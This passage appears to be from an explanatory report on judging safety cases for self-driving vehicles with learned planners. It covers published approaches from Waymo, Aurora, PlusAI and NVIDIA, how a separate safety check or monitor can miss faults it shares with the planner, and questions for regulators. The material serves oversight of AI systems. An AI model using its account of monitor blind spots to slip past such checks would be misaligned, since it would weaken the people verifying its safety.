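Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a largely automated version of this process. A program called the Critic looks for poor driving on the road and in simulation. The company retrains its models on the relevant data, then puts them through simulation and safety reviews. This can correct faults quickly, but each correction is another update that invalidates earlier evidence. The Critic may also miss a fault if it and the planner have learned the same wrong standard of good driving.

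Failure counts reported by the cars omit any failure that the cars don't detect. A car with a wrong position estimate may report no fault, so the operator needs an independent measurement, such as a roadside camera. The operator should also decide in advance which results would lead it to reduce the speed limit or stop the service, because it will be under pressure to keep running when such a result appears.

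### What developers have published

Several companies pair a learned planner with a separate check. Waymo's cars have an onboard validation layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and can reject it. The layer resembles a safety filter, but Waymo describes it as "AI-based" and says it uses reinforcement learning. Waymo's account includes no theorem and no figures for how often the layer intervenes or misses a dangerous path.

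How often the car follows a dangerous path also depends on what the planner and the check have in common. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous path once in 1,000 hours and the check misses one in 1,000 of these paths. If the two fail independently, the car will follow a dangerous path once in a million hours. But if 5 percent of dangerous proposals happen because the sensors missed an object, and the check relies on the same sensors, the rate is at least once in 20,000 hours.

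Aurora's planner learns from expert drivers within fixed rules, which the company calls invariants, such as stopping at red lights. A separate system monitors the vehicle for faults and chooses a response, and the lorries have backup steering, braking and computers. Aurora required a complete safety case before driverless operation and later reported that it had completed safety cases for several releases.

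Aurora's report also describes simulations of fatal crashes on the route between Dallas and Houston. Aurora concluded that its system would have prevented the collision in all 29 cases where it could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash. Even if these cases were a random sample of future dangers, 29 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of about 10 percent.

PlusAI, which is developing driverless lorries with end-to-end AI models, has published the top three levels of its safety case framework. The top claim is that engineering, testing and validation of the system meet best practice for use on public roads. This claim concerns the company's process and sets no limit on how often the lorries may injure someone. The framework calls for metrics and reports at the lowest level, which is not among the three published.

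NVIDIA sells software that runs an end-to-end AI system alongside a safety-certified perception and planning system. The software is already in a production car, the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where it assists a human driver. This is evidence that the architecture is practical, but not that it would be safe without the driver.

In their August 2026 review, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues similarly conclude that most public studies of learned driving report better benchmark results and few offer formal guarantees. They warn that a filter can hide a weak planner, cause deadlock or brake abruptly. They ask researchers to report when and how often the filter intervenes, and how this affects progress, comfort and traffic violations. They also ask for confidence intervals on failure rates and for the share of dangerous plans that a monitor catches.

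Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their sources underrepresent commercial systems, so companies may have much stronger evidence than they publish. A regulator with access to the full file could check this, but outsiders should treat unpublished results as missing evidence.

### Questions that expose a weak case

- **What harm does the top claim limit, and at what rate?** A company can follow every recommended process and still build a dangerous car.
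- **Which assumption fails most often?** A developer who has never measured this has no basis for a risk budget.
- **What does the car do in the first second after each failure?** Ask for recordings of deliberate failures, including some that the developer didn't choose.
- **Where does the calculation multiply two probabilities?** Each multiplication needs evidence that the failures are independent, or a measured rate for both together.
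- **What do the planner and its safety check share?** Sensors, maps, training data and computers can all make them fail together.
- **How many cars can need help at once?** SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars at a public hearing.
- **Where will the cars stop, and how soon can someone move them?** The answer should cover a power cut, a flood and a failed phone network.
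- **Which software version produced each result?** Ask whether different versions can meet on the road, and which tests the developer repeated after the last update.
- **How often does the filter intervene?** A rising rate may mean that the planner is getting worse while the collision count stays at zero.
- **Which result would stop the service, and who decides?** The developer should have written down the threshold before launch and given the decision to someone who doesn't answer for revenue.
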